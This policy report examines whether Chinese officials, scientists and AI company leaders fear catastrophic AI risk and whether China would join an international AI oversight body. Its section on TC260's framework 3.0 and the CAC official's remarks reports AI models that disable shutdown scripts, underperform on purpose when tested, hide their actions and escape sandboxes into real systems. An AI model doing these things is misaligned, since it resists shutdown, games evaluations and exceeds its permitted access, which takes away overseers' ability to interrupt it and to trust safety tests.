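# Chinese views of catastrophic AI risk and China's willingness to join an international AI oversight body

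## What is being asked, and who decides in China?

China and the United States build most of the world's most capable AI systems. For years some leading AI scientists, and more recently the heads of some AI companies, have warned that such systems could kill vast numbers of people or escape human control. Some of them want an international institution to oversee these systems, but it would not cover much of the field if China stayed out. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, with AI among their topics. In Shanghai that July, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed.

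This report asks whether China's AI companies, scientists and officials share the fear of an AI catastrophe, and whether China would take part in a multinational body that oversees AI. The events of one week in September 2026 suggest that an official in Beijing could take the danger seriously and still regard a given remedy as a way to keep China behind. On 10 September Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and reports on it, wrote that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of AI applied to biology. Four days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responding to Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, spoke of "fearmongering", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Amodei had called for a global slowdown in AI development and, in the same essay, for continued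 limits on chip sales to China. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, a US institute, asked in the Los Angeles Times article what cooperation on safety would even look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

China can also take part in international AI governance without much fear of catastrophe. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at a British summit described the risks of the most advanced AI and called for cooperation. The China specialist Matt Sheehan pointed out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being shut out of international governance. Signing kept China in the discussions, whatever its leaders thought of the risks. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects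 the founding of new institutions with a Chinese bid to set the rules, which China could have reason to pursue even if its leaders did not fear catastrophe.

### Catastrophe, and the word *anquan*

Catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes mass death, the collapse of vital systems or a permanent loss of human control. It takes two main forms. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example when a criminal gang attacks a water utility with a model's help or a terrorist uses one to design a pathogen. Loss of control is when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably correct them or shut them down.

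A person can worry about losing control of AI without worrying much about its misuse, or the reverse. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank accepted that very general AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. On misuse, Sheehan suggested in ChinaTalk's May 2026 podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China has been more sceptical than the US about the threat of terrorists with AI-designed weapons because it feels less threatened by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official for China, disagreed, though neither man claimed to have settled the question. Gewirtz thought that the Party is preoccupied with worst cases, and that its relative calm reflects assumptions about how much AI adds to what attackers can already do.

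Chinese statements about AI risk are harder to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and only the context shows which the speaker means. Concerns about "AI *anquan*" can be about a model that resists its operators, a model that hackers can break into, or a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about Taiwan. When the head of the Ministry of State Security called in September 2026 for faster work on a system to manage "AI security risks", an English reader could not tell from the phrase whether he meant runaway models or leaked secrets.

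The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, describes the clearest case of content control being presented as safety. In March 2025, China's internet regulator released standards that require developers to guard against 31 "main safety and security risks", with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample questions, in which efforts to preserve Uyghur culture fall under "undermining national unity". Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a voluntary AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards. The China Media Project infers from this that the signatories probably understood "safety" in the pledge the same way, with political security first.

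That inference seems too strong as a general rule. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The clause appears alongside food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while online content has a separate section. Sheehan concluded that the clause refers to large-scale threats to the public, although it doesn't specify which ones. The context is therefore a better guide to the meaning of *anquan* than the word itself. On ChinaTalk, Sheehan described Beijing's usual approach to a new technology as "control, harness, govern", meaning that it first secures political control, then spreads the technology through the economy, then turns to its side effects. Content rules came first for AI, between 2021 and 2023, but that order is weak evidence that officials care about nothing else.

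The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence in general, so a "super intelligence dialogue" is not necessarily about machines that surpass humans.

### The people who decide

Formal titles are a poor guide to power in Beijing. Sheehan's 2026 map of the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, explains that political power rests with the Chinese Communist Party, which directs state organs through reporting lines or through Party committees inside them. Xi and the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee are at the top. Party commissions below them supervise whole fields. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the cyberspace commission, and Ding Xuexiang chairs the science and technology commission. The State Council, China's cabinet, has issued the large development plans, while ministries and regulators write nearly all the AI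 rules under political direction from above.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs leads China's AI diplomacy, and its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI matters within the ministry. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that on 28 September 2026 the ministry's spokesman welcomed dialogue with Washington and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role. But the ministry communicates foreign policy more than it sets it. Vice Premier He Lifeng, a Politburo member in charge of economic relations with the US, led the Chinese side at talks in New York that month where AI was discussed, according to Global Times' *China, US hold economic and trade talks in New York*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce then announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place within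 the trade consultations. For multilateral governance, Sheehan regards the Foreign Ministry and the Party's foreign affairs commission as the right counterparts. Xi and the Standing Committee, who rank above both, would almost certainly make any decision to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese laboratories.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main domestic regulator. It wrote most of the country's binding AI rules and runs the mandatory registration and testing of models before release. The China Media Project places it directly under the Party's propaganda department. Sheehan instead describes it as the office of the cyberspace commission, and the translation of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* supports him by giving the two names as one body. Either way, the CAC is a Party organ with a strong interest in content. Over roughly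 two years, it has widened its attention to include cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials.

Three economic and scientific agencies share much of the remaining work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses and co-signs the CAC's regulations. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the first national AI plan from 2017, when, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the CAC was marginal. The ministry now serves as the office of the Party's science commission and advises the leadership on where the technology is heading. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, was assigned to coordinate AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared. Beijing never announced this role, and outsiders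 do not know how well it works.

TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, turns broad concerns into tests that companies can run. It issues the AI Safety Governance Framework. Loss of human control features prominently in the second edition, released in September 2025. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* interprets as a sign that the issue is becoming a higher priority. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, heads the group.

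The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the MIIT, tests AI models. In July 2025 it published evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that most published results are anonymous, so readers cannot trace a bad score to its developer. In February 2026 CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks, the dangers specific to the most advanced models.

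State-backed laboratories, above all Shanghai AI Lab, do much of China's technical safety research, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on the subject in June 2023. Their scientists have access to political leaders that few executives have. Wen Gao, who directs a large laboratory and co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophic risks from general AI, is the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. Several institutes also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. But no single agency has both the expertise and the power to oversee AI risk, so an international inspector would have no obvious office to contact. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that Beijing lacks a clearly empowered evaluator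 of frontier risk, and that Washington has a similar gap.

China's AI developers include the large internet groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, and younger, specialised companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Moonshot and MiniMax. *Red Lines* (2026), from a US security think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Many of these systems are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, ranked behind only two US models on one index the following month. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread adoption of such models around the world. Once a company has released the weights, neither it nor the Chinese government can recall them, which limits what any overseer could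 do after release.

These companies have little room to oppose the government in public. Every model legally launched in China must first pass the CAC's standards. Executives remember Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, whose critical speech in 2020 preceded a sweeping crackdown on the technology sector. Officials also overrule firms' business decisions. Gewirtz said on ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories want to buy Nvidia's chips, but regulators have stopped them. CNAS (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release. Sheehan adds that academics usually have more say in policy, and that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than their US peers to shape public debate. A Chinese executive's silence is therefore poor evidence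 of indifference. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) notes that Alibaba's chief, Wu Yongming, called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, and takes this as a sign that the Party-state itself now regards general AI as attainable and necessary, but one company's ambitions are weak evidence of the state's intentions.

### What joining could mean

"International AI body" can refer to at least five kinds of institution, and they ask very different things of a member.

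A forum brings governments together to talk and requires little of them beyond attendance. A scientific panel assesses evidence, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, and leaves governments to decide whether to act on it. A standards body writes common tests and technical rules, which its members may adopt without anyone checking compliance.

An incident channel lets one government warn another that something has gone wrong, but it depends on each side to report its own failures. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification mechanism for national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The mechanism is meant to stop an accident or misunderstanding from growing into a crisis. In mid-November it was not yet working, and senior officials still relied on direct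 contact, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

An inspectorate sends people or uses instruments to check whether members keep their promises. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material. An AI inspectorate might examine data centres, training records or models.

For the second question, an oversight body is an institution that can check what states or companies do with AI. An inspectorate clearly qualifies, and a standards body qualifies if it also audits compliance. The other three kinds do not. Joining such a body means accepting checks by outsiders under agreed rules, which requires much more of Beijing than the 2026 talks did. Many who favour those talks do not want them to lead to such checks. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), for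 example, recommends a modest exchange of technical practice and advises against an arms-control-style deal.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Chinese actors have talked about AI risk more than they have acted on it. A rough scale from weakest to strongest helps to compare their statements and actions.

1. Statements, such as speeches and press conferences. They are cheap, and officials shape them for an audience. Second-hand reports of private agreement are weaker still. Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.
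2. Voluntary pledges, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Zhipu signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A pledge costs little on the day, but it gives outsiders something to hold the signatory to.
3. Published practice, meaning test results, safety policies and safeguards that others can examine. CAICT's anonymous scores only half qualify.
4. Binding rules. These show real commitment, but only to the risk they address. A compulsory test for political content is no evidence of concern about loss of control.
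5. Acts that cost the actor something, such as a delayed release, lost sales or the admission of inspectors.

Beijing's motives can be unclear even when a policy would hurt Chinese companies. If it restricts foreign access to China's best models, Chinese firms will lose customers. Yet a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's July 2026 speech, could not tell whether talk of such limits came from concern about AI that resists human aims or from fear that Chinese know-how would leak abroad.

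The sources also need careful reading, because most English-language readers depend on translations, and translators make different choices. The Party's official English version of the Third Plenum clause refers to "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", whereas Sheehan's more literal version has China establish a system of AI safety "supervision and regulation", which sounds much more like law. Accounts of the bureaucracy also rest partly on private conversations, and Sheehan calls parts of his map informed speculation.

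Concordia AI needs particular care as a source because so much English-language knowledge of the field comes through it. It tests models, hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and has a staff member among the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its work matters more if Chinese concern is serious and growing, which could bias its account. But it also publishes unwelcome findings, including its conclusion in May 2026 that safety against loss of control was stagnating. It seems a good guide to which documents exist and what they contain, but a less certain guide to how much they influence the leadership.

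Other sources have different interests. Global Times is a state-run newspaper. Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers whose chip supply he wants to restrict. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues for maximum pressure through export controls, partly on the prediction that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith.

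## What does the Chinese government say and require about catastrophic AI risk?

Between 2024 and 2026, China's leaders went from general calls for AI supervision to warnings, including from Xi Jinping himself, about losing control of AI. The rules that bind companies changed much less. A chatbot must pass a government review before its public launch, but the review mostly tests whether it gives forbidden answers.

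### From the Third Plenum to Xi's Shanghai speech

The Third Plenum's July 2024 clause on AI *anquan* did not name a particular danger. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, was more specific at Davos in January 2025. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that he called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence.

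A month later the central government published a revised national emergency response plan, which lists AI security alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan directs officials but sets no duties for AI developers. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities. He asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

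Little of this became law. In October 2025 the legislature passed a revision of the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, that added an article on AI. AI Safety in China describes the article as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers and doesn't address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The same month, the Party issued its proposals for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan. They list AI, along with biology, nuclear matters and space, as an emerging field where the state should strengthen its national security capacity. They also call for spreading AI throughout the economy.

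In November 2025, warnings of catastrophe still came mainly from experts. That month an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of threats to "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous experiments. Concordia AI pointed out that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety.

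Xi himself spoke of the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He again asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI should "always remain under human control", as translated in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. MIRI, a US institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, collected its quotations to show that China is willing to coordinate, so its selection favours that view.

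In September, TC260 put Xi's list into the new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework almost word for word, ending with the same demand for human control. Once Xi has said something, a standards committee can build on it without political risk, so this speech matters more than most. But because the framework borrows from the speech, the two are not independent signs of concern.

The Foreign Ministry used similar language. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that on 15 September the spokesman Guo Jiakun called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and cited the new framework. He had complained of "fearmongering" the day before, but he seems to have objected to the American remedy and the motives behind it more than to the idea that AI could escape control.

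### Three versions of one framework

TC260's framework is the fullest public account of what Chinese regulators and their advisers think could go wrong with AI. It is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats it as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps of regulation. Research institutes and companies help draft it under the CAC's guidance. TC260 published the first version in September 2024, the second a year later and the third on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

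TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists loss of control as a future ethical risk, in which AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 describes how this might begin. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* summarises the scenario as a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, after which the system gathers resources, replicates and seeks power. Version 2.0 also adds a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab, in a commentary on the CAC's website, said the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

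TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes some of these risks in the present tense. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and each advance speeds up the next. It also raises the question of whether progress could outpace humans' ability to predict and control it. The framework's list of model flaws now includes deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions.

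A boxed passage in version 3.0 describes incidents reported by the industry. Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Others escaped their test environment and broke into real outside systems to raise their scores, which resembles the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. TC260 concludes that such behaviour endangers people's ability to interrupt a model and makes safety tests less trustworthy. A separate clause covers agents that launch unrequested cyberattacks while pursuing a legitimate goal.

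An appendix on agents sets out ordinary remedies, which OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* compares to personnel management. Under these measures, organisations give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves high-risk actions, and the agent loses its credentials when it goes out of service. These controls are sensible for a company that runs agents, but they would be less effective against a model that can already deceive the people who approve its actions.

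TC260 has named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a risk since the first version of its framework. In 2024 it warned that AI could greatly lower the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use them, and it advised developers to keep sensitive data from these fields out of training sets. In version 2.0 it explained that models learn basic weapons theory from broad training data and add to it with tools that look up outside documents, giving extremists or terrorists know-how that existing controls can't contain. These warnings are weak evidence against Sheehan's suggestion that Beijing worries less than Washington about terrorists with AI-designed weapons, because an advisory text may not reflect what leaders fear. In version 3.0 TC260 uses the broad term "catastrophic risks" in its opening principles and calls for research into agreed norms for dealing with them. The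 OhmyNews commentary says the document covers all the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss and many that they don't.

**Open-weight models.** In 2024 TC260 worried mainly that flaws in one model would pass to the many products built on it. By version 2.0 it was also worried about people abusing open models, a change the Carnegie Endowment noted. Version 3.0 states most plainly that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that no developer can repair every copy. But the same clause begins with the faults of closed models, whose makers set the safety rules alone, where outside auditors can't check them. TC260 presents both as weaknesses to manage, and the clause doesn't suggest that any model might be too dangerous to release.

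The opening principles of version 3.0 make promoting innovation the "first priority." The document also shows how broad the Chinese idea of AI risk is. TC260 lists export controls by "individual countries" that cut off supplies among the dangers inherent in AI, in the same group as faulty chips and compromised software. US-China talks on the risks in this document would therefore include US policy.

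### What the regulator said in September 2026

The CAC has also warned about AI risks in its own name. On 1 September 2026, two weeks before TC260 published version 3.0, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five challenges from AI at a press conference. According to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, Wang said that recent incidents at several technology giants had highlighted the risk of advanced models losing control, and that some models had bypassed their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them, and gained access to real systems outside. Western safety researchers have a similar concern.

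Wang made the narrower claim that AI has lowered the barriers to entry in biology and genetics, which could lead to more violations of research ethics. The Global Times account does not mention engineered pathogens or weapons, so the remark is weak evidence that the CAC fears a man-made pandemic. TC260's clauses on weapons are better evidence. Wang's fifth challenge was "technological hegemony", which covered export controls and misleading foreign test reports on Chinese models.

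### What a public AI service must pass

China has no single AI statute. The CAC and other agencies issue binding measures for individual technologies, such as recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. A recent example is the regulation on AI companions described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. This regulation shows that regulators will write strict rules against harms they recognise.

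The most important of these measures for general-purpose models took effect in August 2023 and applies to generative AI services for the Chinese public. Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every general chatbot, needs a security assessment and a registration. The measure exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and run it internally without this review, even though a model could escape its operators before launch.

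The company first tests its model against TC260's requirements, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with information about its training data and safeguards. Officials there run their own tests and pass the file to the national regulator, which makes the final decision.

TC260 set the pass marks in a February 2024 technical document. At least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 or more answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether. The tests are based on 31 risks in five groups: political and other illegal content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights, and unreliability in sensitive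 uses such as medicine.

These tests check what a model will say, so they would probably catch a chatbot that praised terrorism or explained how to build a bomb. A safety evaluation for catastrophic risk has to check other things, such as how much a model could help a skilled attacker once its safeguards have failed, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. TC260's 2024 document advised developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it included no tests for these dangers. When China finalised its first national standards on AI security in 2025, AI Safety in China found that they concentrated on current harms and left out emerging frontier risks.

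No binding Chinese rule in force in autumn 2026 appears to require developers to test for catastrophic capabilities. Wang Zhiwei, of the Cyberspace Administration of China's data and technology centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. According to the article, the intended system would combine company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

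Agents may be the first area where this changes. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. CNA reports that developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. TC260 published a 90-page study of agents that sets out 11 security threats. Most are near-term problems such as data leaks, but the study also includes measures to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene, according to AI Safety in China. China has also started to draft a national standard on agent safety that, unlike the frameworks, would be mandatory. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the first in the world. The standard would be strong evidence of official concern if it made developers test for escape and deception, but much weaker evidence if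 it covered only permissions and leaks.

The government can hold back AI products. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and several released major products once the rules took effect. So far, no Chinese regulator has publicly stopped a launch because a model was too capable.

In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines for classifying AI security incidents by type and severity, and for responding to them. AI Safety in China describes the guidelines as a foundation for emergency response, but they include little on frontier risks.

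### The national AI law

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. In late 2025 Concordia AI judged that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times.

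Legal scholars have written their own draft AI laws, which have no legal force. One group is centred on the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other on the China University of Political Science and Law. Concordia AI found that both groups gave more attention to extreme risks in early 2026. The Academy group's draft would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess the risk of catastrophic crises caused by a technical loss of control or by cascading failures. Zhou Hui, who leads that group, has also proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems under strict conditions. He concedes, however, that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law.

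These scholars' drafts are weak evidence of what the government intends. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that academic debates have had limited influence on policy, and that the CAC has preferred TC260's yearly framework to new binding law. Scholars were still producing drafts in October 2026, when Concordia AI covered them again.

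### Evidence that catastrophe ranks low

A 58-page report published in November 2025 by CAICT, a think tank, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. The report assessed each risk by its severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind it. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI about as capable as humans across most tasks), scored very high on severity and low on the other two. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are much less harmful but already happen, ranked higher.

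The report also did not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had stressed them before. It did call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. The report seems to accept that the danger is real and to assume there is time to prepare.

It is less clear how much the ranking still matters. It rests on an estimate of likelihood, and TC260's account of models escaping their test environments suggests that at least some officials had raised their estimate by September 2026. Less than three months after the report, CAICT expanded its benchmark to include deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would run and publish the rest. CAICT and TC260 also report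 to different bodies, so their documents may reflect different priorities within the state.

The State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control on 27 November 2025. It says the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses are "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters don't mention dangers from AI. Concordia AI suggests that the government may have mentioned chemicals to publicise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had hosted jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Other Chinese government bodies had referred to biological and nuclear risks from AI elsewhere, so the omission is weak evidence that Beijing dismisses those risks. It does suggest that those risks had not yet become a routine part of Chinese arms control policy.

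Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May 2026 that, according to people who work in the field, Chinese industry was still occupied mainly with US chip restrictions, registration, content compliance and copyright. Many Chinese experts felt that their country already had a fairly complete system of AI governance while the US lacked even a basic federal one, and wondered why the US presented itself as the leader on safety. Their question is reasonable, but a system built to check content doesn't address the catastrophic risks that worry Western developers.

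### Is political control the real concern?

The Chinese government arguably cares mainly about its own power. Its compulsory tests put political content first. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The third framework covers threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare". According to the commentary in OhmyNews, Americans fear that the technology will escape humanity, while China fears that it will escape the order of state and society.

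This reading explains the binding rules well, but it explains the rest less well. A government that cared only about censorship would not need to describe models that sabotage their own shutdown, or to start work on a mandatory standard for agents. In the article, Chen also warned that US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, a fear about rival powers and cyberattacks that has little to do with forbidden speech. The May 2026 ChinaTalk discussion described AI safety as having risen on Beijing's agenda, though the leadership had not made up its mind.

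The two concerns also overlap, because the Party could not control an AI system that nobody can shut down. A leadership preoccupied with control therefore has its own reason to fear such a system. The same preoccupation could lead it to trust its own regulators with the problem and to resist letting foreigners examine Chinese systems. The evidence up to autumn 2026 fits a government that takes loss of control seriously as a possibility, expects to manage it through standards and state supervision, and has so far used the force of law for other priorities.

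## What do Chinese company leaders, scientists and the public believe?

Several scientists who advise the Chinese government have warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. The best-documented remarks by leaders of Chinese AI companies are about other things, mostly jobs, competition with the US and what to build next. It would be a mistake to assume that the companies share the scientists' views.

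### Company leaders

Liang Wenfeng's opinion probably matters more than anyone else's at DeepSeek, the company he founded. WireScreen (2026) reports, using Chinese corporate filings, that he has an 81.6 percent economic interest in DeepSeek's Hangzhou company and that he kept voting control after a funding round in June. But he rarely speaks in public, and outsiders can't tell from his silence what he thinks about catastrophic risk. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, wrote in November that Liang's last public appearance was at a meeting with Xi in February, and that DeepSeek had since skipped nearly all the major technology conferences.

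Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told the World Internet Conference on 7 November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's future impact on humanity, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). The longer quotations in TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* are about work, not catastrophe. Chen expected AI to start replacing some jobs within five to ten years and to take over most human work within ten to twenty, and he wanted technology companies to act as "defenders". Thorbecke wrote that his warning touched on a topic Beijing had spent years trying to suppress, so Chen was probably not repeating an official line.

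Leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates only about half of the transcript, so topics missing from it may still have been discussed. The translated half suggests that these companies are trying to build some of the abilities TC260 lists as dangers, such as self-awareness. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said he wanted to teach machines a kind of self-awareness, so that a model could explain its goals and why it produced something. He may be right that such a model would be easier to supervise.

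TC260 was also worried about AI self-improvement. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said it was already happening, citing Anthropic's Claude, which he said had written 95 percent of the code for its own project. He saw this as a gradual change rather than a sudden leap.

Yang Zhilin, who heads Moonshot, came closest to addressing fear of AI directly. In ChinaTalk's summary of his talk, he quoted output from Moonshot's own model, Kimi: giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and fear must not stop progress. He seems to know the arguments for caution and to reject them as a reason to slow down, but this is weak evidence of his beliefs because the account is secondhand and the words he quoted were a chatbot's.

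There is even less evidence about the views of Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026), he predicted that AI would train AI and stressed the need for "AI safety education". For MiniMax and ByteDance, company decisions are better evidence than anything their leaders have said. MiniMax signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in early 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department.

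Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society heard similar views in private conversations around the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2026, which he describes in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). His contacts, most of them unnamed, told him that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of following government rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. They also said the laboratories thought of AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and as one long-term goal among several. Someone who expects that kind of AGI has good reason to worry about unemployment, as Chen does, and less reason to worry about machines taking power.

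Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power will test less thoroughly. This is plausible, but a company that wants more chips would make this argument whether or not it cared about safety.

Western developers disagree among themselves too. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears. Leading Chinese academics and industry figures also signed, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer,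 Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

The Western signatories went on building more powerful models. Altman had predicted years earlier that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively* quotes this prediction alongside Chen's milder remarks. So an executive's fear of catastrophe is a poor predictor of restraint in either country.

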